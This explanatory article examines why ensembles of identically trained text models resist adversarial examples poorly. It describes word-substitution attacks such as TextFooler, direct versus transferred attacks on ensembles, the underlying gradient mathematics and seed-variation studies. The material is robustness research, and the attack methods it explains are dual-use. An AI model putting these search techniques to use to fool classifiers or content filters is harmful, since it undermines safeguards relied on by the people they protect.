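# Why ensembling gives little protection against adversarial examples in neural text models

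## Adversarial text, ensembles and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err, even though a person would judge that the correct answer is still the same. Some early examples targeted spam filters, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces demonstrations of these attacks to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an efficient way to produce such inputs for neural networks, and researchers later found the same weakness in models that read text.

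One proposed defence is the ensemble, a group of models that combine their scores or votes into a single prediction. The simplest way to build one is to train the same model several times, varying only the random choices made in training. These ensembles are usually a little more accurate than a single model on ordinary text. They tend to gain much less robustness than one might expect against an attacker who targets the whole group at once, largely because the copies resemble each other.

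### Changing the words but not the answer

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, attacked a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. It was made by fine-tuning, or further training, BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of general text. The classifier correctly labelled as negative a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack CD. Changing "film" to "films" switched the label to positive, although the reviewer's opinion was clearly the same.

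A word-substitution attack searches for replacement words, usually synonyms, that change the model's prediction. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the best-known attacks of this type, TextFooler, which needs only the scores that a model assigns to each label. It first ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and recording how far the correct label's score falls. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and uses a separate sentence-similarity model to discard any that would change the sentence's meaning too much. If one of the remaining candidates flips the prediction, the search ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

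On a set of short movie reviews, this attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed about one word in six and submitted an average of 166 trial texts per review. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. BERT is therefore fairly robust to clumsy synonyms, and most of the damage comes from choosing which words to replace.

An attacker on an image classifier can use the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would change the model's error, to shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text is discrete, so it can't be changed this gradually. There is no word halfway between "film" and "films", and a reader can see every substitution. Changing a single word can also change the correct label. In one positive review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", and a classifier that then answers "negative"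 has arguably made no mistake.

The examples themselves therefore need checking. The usual term is validity, which *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines as keeping the original text's class label, as judged by people. The result depends a good deal on what people are asked. In the study by Jin and colleagues, raters gave the original and the altered movie review the same label in 92% of cases. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 that stands for "agree". In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers rated substitutions both as isolated word pairs and in context. For an attack that takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, the ratings were lower in context because the words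 were often related but in the wrong sense.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until raters agreed that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. The share of movie reviews on which the attack succeeded fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, which suggests that much of the apparent fragility of text classifiers came from poor substitutions. The stricter filter requires more than validity, though, since a swap can change the meaning of a bad review and still leave it a bad review. The rate of valid successes for this kind of search is probably between the two figures. Valid examples do exist. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people edit texts with live feedback from a sentiment classifier, and the participants produced a substantial number of meaning-preserving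 substitutions that fooled it. Any comparison between an ensemble and a single model has to use the same filter for both, because changing the filter can affect the result far more than changing the model.

### How a seed ensemble works

Training a neural network is partly random. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start at random values. Training then adjusts them in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples, and the order of the batches is random. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of internal units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, describes the seed as the number that initialises the random number generator behind all these choices. A seed ensemble is a set of models that share architecture, data and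 training recipe and differ only in the seed. If the models are based on a model such as BERT, they also share nearly all their starting weights, which come from the same earlier training, and only a small output layer starts at random.

There are two common ways to combine the members. Averaging takes the probability that each of K members assigns to a label y for a text x and computes

p̄(y | x) = [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + p_K(y | x)] / K,

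and the label with the highest average wins. Voting counts only each member's preferred label. *CharacterBERT* (2020) provides an example of voting, with ten fine-tuned copies of each model combined nine at a time by majority. The two rules can disagree. If three members give "positive" probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40, the average is 0.60 and the ensemble answers "positive", while a vote goes two to one for "negative".

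Ensembling usually raises clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Improving BERT Fine-Tuning via Self-Ensemble and Self-Distillation*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT with four different seeds and summed the models' probabilities, which picks the same label as averaging them. The error rate fell from 5.80% to 5.60% on IMDb film reviews, from 5.71% to 5.41% on news topics, and from 30.37% to 29.44% on predicting the star rating of Yelp reviews. The gains were small but consistent across the study's seven datasets. *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) reports that an ensemble was the best method on all six of its datasets, although the ensemble's members also differed in their training settings.

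*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that averaging helps by compensating for unlucky training runs. Ten image classifiers that differed only in their seeds had almost identical accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, at about 71.7% with a standard deviation of 0.43 points, but an ensemble that averaged them reached 76.85%. The paper proposes that real data often contain several features that would each suffice to identify a class, and that each network learns only some of them, depending on its random start. An input that lacks the features one network relies on may still have those another relies on. In a simplified setting, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this mechanism can reduce the error to about a fiftieth of a single network's. They also found that ensembles brought no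 benefit on artificial data without such redundant features, so the gain depends on the data as well as on the randomness.

If averaging corrects ordinary mistakes, it might also correct the mistakes that an attacker provokes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stated the hypothesis that individual models have "strange quirks" and that averaging over many models makes adversarial examples "wash out". This is plausible if an adversarial text exploits an accident of one training run, such as an odd reaction to "films" that no feature of the task requires. A run with another seed would have different accidents, so the attacker would need a single text that exploits the accidents of most members at once, and such texts should be rare. If an altered review had a 20% chance of fooling each of five members independently, it would fool a majority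 of them only about 6% of the time, and adding members would lower that figure further. The defender would not need to know anything about the attack in advance.

The argument assumes that the members' errors are nearly independent and that the altered review is a random draw, but a real attacker searches for the rare text that fools most members. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy first tested the hypothesis on networks that classify handwritten digits, and found that ensembling gave only limited resistance to adversarial examples.

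### Direct and transferred attacks

A direct attack searches for adversarial examples using the outputs or gradients of the system under test. If that system is an ensemble, the search uses the combined output of all its members. The search method depends on what the attacker can see, and NIST distinguishes several cases.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute gradients. An ensemble does not prevent this, because the average of several networks is in effect one larger network with its own gradient. For text, the gradient does not directly give an adversarial example, but it indicates which words are worth replacing. A score-based attack, such as TextFooler, uses only the probabilities that the system returns. The same procedure works against an ensemble. The attacker submits altered texts, reads the averaged scores and keeps the substitution that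 lowers the score most. A decision-based attack uses only the final label, such as an ensemble's majority vote. Hiding the scores makes the search harder, because a substitution that nearly works looks the same as one that does nothing, but the adversarial examples still exist and there are methods for finding them. NIST reports that recent attacks without inside knowledge of the model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

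In a transferred attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples against one model and then tries them, unchanged, on another model or on an ensemble. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of image and multimodal systems, describes this condition as the absence of any "target-side adaptation". The threat is realistic where the attacker cannot query the target, or cannot query it often without drawing attention. Transferred attacks are also convenient for researchers, who can test any number of defences with one set of adversarial texts.

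### The measures, and how they can mislead

In a hypothetical test set of 100 reviews, a single model labels 90 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. A direct attack finds valid adversarial examples for 72 of those 90. The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled inputs on which the attack works, which is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains when the attacker may alter every input. It is 18%, because only 18 of the 100 reviews are still labelled correctly, and the ten that the model originally mislabelled also count as errors.

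Now a seed ensemble labels 92 of the 100 reviews correctly, including the 90 that the single model had right. A direct attack on the ensemble succeeds on 69 of the 92, which leaves a robust accuracy of 23%. A tester in a hurry takes the 72 texts that fooled the single model and tries those on the ensemble, leaving the other 28 reviews as they were. Half of the 72 work. The transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples for one model that also fool another, is therefore 50%. (Between two copies of a model that differ only in random initialisation, the name for this figure is the base transfer rate.)

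| | Single model, direct attack | Ensemble, direct attack | Ensemble, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Successful adversarial examples | 72 of 90 | 69 of 92 | 36 of 72 |
| Accuracy under attack | 18% | 23% | 56% |

The last two columns describe the same ensemble. Its real improvement over the single model is five percentage points, but on the transferred texts robustness appears to triple, from 18% to 56%.

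Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, so either figure can be converted into the other. The fall from 86.0% to 11.5% that Jin and colleagues measured is therefore the same result as the 86.6% success rate that Morris and colleagues reported. The stricter attack's 10.6% success rate would leave BERT with a robust accuracy of about 77%.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly under every permitted change. No attack tries every change, so if the adversarial examples are valid, the measured figure can be too high but not too low. The weaker the search, the larger the possible error. With the strict filter in place, Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's search with a genetic algorithm, which generates and recombines many candidate texts. The new search used about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27, but the attack's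 success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, so the original search had missed little in that case.

An attack transferred from another model can miss most of the adversarial examples that a direct attack would find. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-examined a defence for image classifiers that passes each picture through a network trained to clean it. The defence had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose makers did not know how it worked. It kept 75% accuracy on adversarial images made for the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the cleaner and the classifier together as one network, with the same limit on how far the image could change, accuracy fell to 0%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore asks evaluators to give the attack end-to-end access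 to the defence.

Testing on adversarial texts made against a single model is especially likely to overstate the robustness of seed ensembles. TextFooler stops at the first substitution that flips the prediction, so its texts often lie just past the attacked model's decision boundary. Averaging in four more models moves that boundary slightly, and the ensemble then classifies some of the old texts correctly, even if one more synonym would make it misclassify them again.

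## What averaging can and cannot remove, in mathematics

When an ensemble averages its members' scores, effects that differ between members partly cancel, but an effect common to all of them is not reduced. How much averaging weakens adversarial examples therefore depends on how much of each model's sensitivity comes from its own training run and how much it shares with the other members. The extra effort an attacker needs can be calculated from this proportion. Even when the members share nothing, averaging gives much less protection than the earlier estimate for five independent voters suggested.

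### A shared part and private parts

A text model first turns each word into a list of numbers, so a text is a point in a space with many dimensions. The model's scores change smoothly as the point moves. The margin of member k is its score for the correct label minus its score for the strongest wrong label, and the member is right as long as the margin is positive. A small move δ changes the margin by about w_k · δ, where w_k is the gradient of the margin and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

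Suppose that all K members have the same margin and gradients of length 1. Each gradient then splits into two parts:

w_k = s + r_k

The part s is the same for every member and has squared length ρ. The part r_k is private to member k and has squared length 1 − ρ. The private parts are at right angles to s and to each other, so ρ is the cosine of the angle between any two members' gradients. It is 1 if the members respond identically and 0 if their responses have nothing in common.

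The right angles are a reasonable assumption for a seed ensemble. If s is the average gradient over all possible seeds, the private parts are independent draws with mean zero, so their dot products also average to zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, those products will usually be small, provided the private variation isn't concentrated in a few dimensions.

The ensemble's gradient is the average of its members' gradients, s + (r₁ + … + r_K)/K. The sum of the K private components has squared length K(1 − ρ), and dividing the sum by K divides its squared length by K². By Pythagoras, the squared length of the ensemble's gradient is therefore ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

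An attacker who may move the input by a distance ε does most damage by moving straight against the gradient. Against a single model, this lowers the margin by ε. A direct attack on the ensemble lowers the average margin by

ε √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

A transferred attack moves against the gradient of member 1 instead. It lowers that member's margin by ε and every other member's by ρε, so the average falls by

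ε (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

The factor for the transferred attack is the square of the factor for the direct attack. Unless the members are identical, both factors are below 1 and the transferred attack is weaker. To flip the ensemble, an attacker using either method has to multiply the size of the change by 1 divided by that method's factor. The figures for 12 members are as follows.

| ρ | Effect of direct attack | Budget needed | Effect of transferred attack | Budget needed | Direct budget, unlimited members |
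|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 3.46 times | 0.08 | 12 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.36 times | 0.54 | 1.85 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 times | 0.91 | 1.10 times | 1.05 times |

Even with no shared part, the budget for a direct attack grows only as the square root of the number of members, because the attacker can combine a little of every member's private weakness in one change. Doubling the budget takes four models, and increasing it tenfold takes a hundred. With a shared part, the budget also has a ceiling. As K grows, the private term vanishes and the budget approaches 1/√ρ times that for one model. At ρ = 0.5, this limit is 1.41 times the budget for one model, and three members already reach 1.22 times. At ρ = 0.9, no number of members can raise the budget by more than about 5.4%.

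The attacker does not need to know which part is shared, since following the ensemble's gradient is enough. With 12 members and ρ = 0.5, 92% of the squared length of that gradient lies along s. A 5% increase in the budget an attack needs also need not raise accuracy under attack by 5%, because it saves only the inputs that the attacker could previously flip with almost none of the budget to spare.

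The same expression appears in work on random noise. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) modelled image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They derived that averaging k members multiplies the variance caused by the noise by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, or ζ + (1 − ζ)/k, where ζ is the correlation between two members' responses to the same noise. If the responses are linear and the noise is equally strong in every direction, ζ plays the same role as ρ.

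For small networks trained on noisy images, Horváth and colleagues estimated ζ at about 0.82. If ρ is also 0.82, a direct attack on 12 members requires 1.09 times the budget of an attack on one model, and adding more members can raise this to at most 1.10 times. They also found that the differences between runs on the unaltered image were practically uncorrelated, so averaging can remove nearly all of them. This would explain how an ensemble can improve clean accuracy but gain little against a direct attack.

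The figure of 0.82 may not carry over to text models, or even to other image models. Training the members to be less sensitive can make them more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports this effect from lowering the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. Each member became more robust, but adversarial examples transferred more easily between members and the ensemble did worse. In the model above, shortening every gradient by 10% raises the budget for a single network by 11%. If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 at the same time, the budget for an ensemble of 12 falls by about 4%.

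### The same argument with whole words

A word-substitution attack must choose from a list of permitted swaps, and each swap affects the ensemble's members differently. In a hypothetical case, three members all classify a review correctly, each with a margin of 1. The synonym filter allows four swaps, each at a different place in the text, and the attacker may use two of them. The table lists how much each swap, and each of two pairs of swaps, lowers each member's margin.

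| Swap | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| C and D | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

An attacker targeting member 1 chooses A and C, which lower its margin from 1 to −0.45. The other two members' margins stay positive, at 0.35 and 0.25. The average margin is 0.05, so the ensemble still answers correctly. An attacker who reads the averaged score chooses C and D instead, which lower every member's margin to −0.05, so all three members and the ensemble are wrong.

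C and D would have fooled member 1 as well. The first attacker chose A instead only because it did more damage to the one model under attack. Texts made to fool a single model can therefore fail against an ensemble even when the ensemble has a weakness that is just as easy to exploit.

Averaging removed some adversarial examples here. Of the six possible pairs, three flip member 1 (a fourth, A with B, brings it to an exact tie) and only one flips the average. Someone picking pairs at random would succeed a third as often against the ensemble as against member 1, but a direct attack only has to find one pair that works.

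If the filter had rejected D, no pair of swaps would have fooled the ensemble, while A and C together would still have fooled member 1. A seed ensemble can therefore improve robustness on texts that offer few swaps that work across members. Adding members would not help against C and D, because a swap that lowers every member's margin by the same amount lowers the average by that amount too.

### Where the simple model fails

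Both calculations add up effects as if each model were linear. Real networks are nonlinear, and replacing a word is a large change, so the combined effect of two swaps may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging probabilities adds to the problem, because a probability barely changes while a model is confident but changes steeply near the decision boundary. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which rates ensembles by how much their members' gradients differ, explicitly relies on the same linear approximation and assumes only that it holds for most inputs and small changes. In the image experiments of Horváth and colleagues, the approximation was good under weak noise and began to fail when the noise was four times as strong.

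Curvature can help either the attacker or the ensemble. An attacker who recomputes the gradient after every step can follow the curve, but members that agree near the original text may disagree further away from it.

Members also rarely have equal margins. Suppose two members with ρ = 0.9 have margins of 1.0 and 0.2 on some input. The average margin is 0.6, and a direct attack needs a change of about 0.62, compared with 0.2 for the weaker member and 1.0 for the stronger. The ensemble protects the defender against the risk of deploying the weaker model alone, but on this input it is easier to fool than the stronger one.

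*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) points out that multiplying a model's output by a constant enlarges its margin without making it any more robust. Robustness depends on the margin relative to the model's sensitivity to input changes. Members that produce scores on a larger scale can dominate an average of raw scores even if they are no more robust than the others.

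In the linear model with equal margins, a majority vote is slightly easier to attack than an average, as long as the attacker can find a suitable change without seeing the scores. An attacker facing 13 voters needs to flip only seven of them and can ignore the other six. The smallest change that does this is the same as the smallest change that flips the average of those seven. At ρ = 0.5, it takes 1.32 times the budget for one model, whereas flipping the average of all 13 takes 1.36 times. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives the usual argument for voting, that an adversarial text must deceive a majority of the members and that this is much harder than deceiving one, but in this example it takes only 32% more budget.

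### What the theorems prove

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a model's prediction on a given input, so no future attack of that size can succeed. The most general result for averaged ensembles comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*. For members with equal weights, it guarantees that the prediction survives every change of size up to r if, for each wrong label,

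length of average gradient ≤ (average margin)/r − βr,

where β limits how quickly the members' gradients can change. If the prediction does survive all such changes, the same inequality must hold with + βr in place of − βr. When β is zero the two conditions coincide, and the largest safe change is exactly the average margin divided by the length of the average gradient, as in the calculation above. For two members with equal margins and no curvature, their comparison with a single model also reduces to the formula given earlier, with K = 2.

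Yang and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of sufficiently smooth models is more robust than its members unless their gradients point in almost the same direction. This is correct, but the advantage may be tiny. With two members whose gradients have a cosine of 0.9, the largest safe change to the input grows by 2.6%.

Ordinary networks curve so much that the theorem guarantees almost nothing for them. Yang and colleagues therefore used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label. The more consistent the labels, the larger the change the method can certify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one network trained for this purpose had a certified accuracy of 21.9% against changes of size 1.5, and an average of three such networks had 24.2%. Some other gains were larger, up to about six percentage points for networks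 with simpler training.

Horváth and colleagues obtained bigger improvements by averaging networks that differed only in their random seeds. Averaging ten networks raised the mean certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.535 to 0.648 with basic noise training, but only from 0.707 to 0.730 with a method that trains on adversarial examples. Three to five networks were enough for most of the benefit. The 21% increase with basic noise training is more than a ρ of 0.82 would allow, probably in part because the ensemble also corrected some mistakes on unattacked inputs, where accuracy rose from 65.8% to 69.0%.

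Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, tends to flatten a network's response. The network then struggles to separate two unaltered examples that lie close together but belong to different classes. Deng and Mu (2023) prove in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* that averaging two adversarially trained networks gives a lower expected error on these pairs than using one. The proof assumes that each network classifies an example correctly with a probability of at least 42.5% and is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

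The gain comes from cases where one network is right about the first example and the other is right about the second, which makes the average right about both. Deng and Mu calculate how often this happens by multiplying the two networks' probabilities, which treats their successes as independent. Two networks that always agreed would never produce such a case. The proof also treats one network's successes on the two examples as independent, although its assumptions make them mutually exclusive. Correcting this lowers the threshold to one third but does not change the conclusion. The theorem does not model an attacker, so it gives a reason to expect ensembles to recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but not to withstand a direct attack.

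A Rashomon set is the set of models that fit the same data about equally well. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the chance of a majority vote failing on an adversarially altered input falls exponentially with the number of members if their failures are independent, and gives a similar bound for correlated members. This generalises the earlier calculation with five voters and depends just as much on independence, so a direct attack undermines it for the same reason.

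Some certificates account for an attacker with full knowledge of every member. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, treated the averaged ensemble as one network and certified it with an existing method for single networks. On handwritten digits, with a limit on the change to each pixel, they certified 72.7% of test images for one network, 78.1% for the best average of two, 85.3% for five and 85.6% for ten. They had trained each member to resist attacks on different digits, so the results show what deliberate specialisation can achieve, not what to expect from members that differ only in their seeds.

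For voting ensembles, they also tried certifying each member separately and counting how many were safe. With five members, this method certified almost no images, probably because each specialist was reliable only on its own digits and three of them had to be safe at once. The method is also too pessimistic because it ignores that the attacker must fool several members with the same change.

The second of these limits applies to a result in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), which describes a detector for instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. The detector combines decisions from several layers of one model and raises a false alarm only if at least Γ layers flip. The paper proves that a change to the model's internal values cannot cause a false alarm if it is smaller than the Γ-th smallest of the layers' safe radii. It presents this radius as exact, but in general it is only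 a lower bound, because a single change may need to be larger to flip Γ layers at once. For the 13 voters above, each with a safe radius of 1, the same rule would guarantee a radius of 1, but an attacker needs a change of size 1.32.

Combining valid certificates can even produce an invalid one. A cascading ensemble runs its members in turn and returns the first certified answer. Mangal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, showed that the cascade may still change its answer within the certified distance, because a different member may answer for the altered input.

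Most of these guarantees limit the distance an input may move, which gives little direct information about how many words an attacker may replace. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) certifies against a limited number of discrete changes, in images and molecules. But its "ensemble" is a single model averaged over randomly altered copies of the input, and the guarantee does not depend on using different seeds.

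## What a different seed, batch order or dropout mask changes in a model

An ensemble can gain less the more its members have in common. Several groups have trained the same text model many times and compared the copies, though without attacking them. Copies with almost identical accuracy on ordinary text can differ widely on unusual sentences, so they don't share all their weaknesses. But there are also sentences that nearly every copy gets wrong, and an attacker may need only those to fool the ensemble.

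### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for training models to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the random starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

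On new pairs of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 72%. All 100 copies were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, about a third of a typical copy's errors. Some of those examples are arguably mislabeled. Others require counting or basic world knowledge, such as what it means to nod.

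McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model that uses it will conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, while random guessing would give 50%.

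| Type of pair | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies had clearly learned different things about subjects and objects, although their ordinary test scores did not show it. But nearly every copy made the same mistake on passives, predicting that "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies that the student stopped the doctor. HANS also tests two other shortcuts, and no copy scored above 24% on the cases where those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

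Variation of this kind does not necessarily help an ensemble, because voting removes a mistake only when most of the copies don't make it. The copies averaged 19% accuracy on the swapped pairs, so a majority vote of all 100 could be right on at most about 38% of the pairs, since each correct verdict needs more than 50 correct votes. The best single copy scored 66%.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that which one a training run reaches depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this problem underspecification and reports evidence of it in every application it examines. Models that were equally accurate on ordinary test data behaved differently on stress tests, even when only the seed had changed.

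### Starting weights and batch order

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) separately varied two of the random choices that a seed controls, the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. They fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times across four tasks. For three of the tasks, they combined each of 25 sets of starting weights with each of 25 data orders. For the fourth and largest, they used 15 of each.

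The output layer holds only 0.0006% of the model's weights, but its starting values mattered about as much as the data order. On a paraphrase recognition task, the score had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across all runs. Holding either the starting weights or the data order fixed reduced this only to 5.8 or 5.9 points, so one source of randomness is enough to produce almost the full spread.

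Much of this spread came from runs that failed to learn the task and did little better than always giving the most common answer. On the largest dataset, which has 67,000 movie-review sentiment examples, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points. A defender would discard failed runs before building an ensemble, so the large spread on small datasets exaggerates the useful differences between members.

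Test scores can also differ between runs partly by luck, because a test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates how much of the spread is luck, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of two sizes of BERT on the same paraphrase task. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but it would have been only about 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Its runs were almost equally good overall and differed mainly in which examples they got wrong. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so some runs really were worse than others.

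Experiments with other networks also suggest that almost any disturbance can make two runs diverge. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, for language models with 300 million weights, varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, with data order contributing more. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found that the starting weights contributed more in image classifiers. In the same study, two runs with the same starting weights and data order still gave somewhat different predictions, because calculations on a graphics processor are not exactly repeatable. None of these experiments varied the dropout masks alone, but a new sequence of masks changes every training step, so it probably has a similar effect.

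### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

A new fine-tuning seed changes only the last stage of training, so the ensemble's members all start from the same pretrained weights. They inherit whatever the pretrained model learned about which words have similar meanings, including any mistakes. Changing the pretraining seed as well gives each model different initial weights and a different order of pretraining text, but the models still share their architecture and data. McCoy and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and conjectured that their fine-tuned copies would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately.

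For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, which helps explain why ensembles of fine-tuned models usually share a single pretraining run. Sellam and colleagues then fine-tuned each model five times per task and measured how often two of the resulting classifiers gave the same answer.

| Test set | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
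|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentiment | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, where shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |

On all three test sets, separate pretraining increased disagreement by about half. On MNLI, for example, it rose from 6.4% to 9.9% of the examples. The increase was closer to a fifth on two other tasks, judging grammar and spotting duplicate questions. Copies that differed only in fine-tuning therefore already showed most of the disagreement. Even with separate pretraining, members still agree on more than nine out of ten ordinary examples.

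The pretraining run may matter more for adversarial inputs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small language models and found that models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same adversarial prompts, while those from different runs were vulnerable to noticeably different ones. Ensembles of reward models, which score text for quality, also involve a choice between the two kinds of seed.

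### Copies of newer language models

More recent studies have also found stable averages and less stable individual answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two copies agreed on about 98% of examples in a sentiment task but on only 68% in COPA, a small test of reasoning about causes and effects. Copies tended to agree more on tasks with more training data, but the relationship was not strong.

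van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs of models that generate text, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model in which training had become unstable. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. It was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These models are small, with at most 410 million weights, and some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing at questions that none of them can answer reliably.

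*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models' next-word predictions differed across five of the ten seeds for each size. The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They may therefore also differ in how they respond to word-substitution attacks, which mostly replace content words, often with rarer ones. However, the study measured agreement when the models predicted a rare word, which may differ from how they respond when an attacker puts one into a review.

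Model size also appears to affect how much copies differ. In the same study, copies of the larger models became more alike again late in training, while copies of the smallest ended about as different as they had begun. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, with random weights and retrained each model 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training mix, copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into a group that learned to answer in the required format and a group that scored close to zero. All 80 copies of the model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format. Differences found in small models may therefore shrink in larger ones, at least for skills that the larger models learn reliably.

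Changing the seed can change a model's overall scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a Llama model with about a billion weights could score from 0.73 to 0.82 on a measure of harmful answers, depending on the fine-tuning seed, although some of that range came from randomness in generating the answers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average scores across three pretraining seeds differed by 0.5 points on a range of tasks and by 1.6 points on a grammar test.

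Models can also differ internally and still behave alike, so different weights don't guarantee different mistakes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how copies of a very small language model work out the meaning of ambiguous words. The copies' performance developed in much the same way during training, but the components most responsible for it were in different layers.

### Dropout masks in one trained network

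Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, so each pass over the same input switches off a different random set of units and can give a different prediction. Averaging several passes gives a kind of ensemble from a single model, which takes less compute than training several models. Changing the dropout masks during training, by contrast, alters the course of training and produces a second set of weights.

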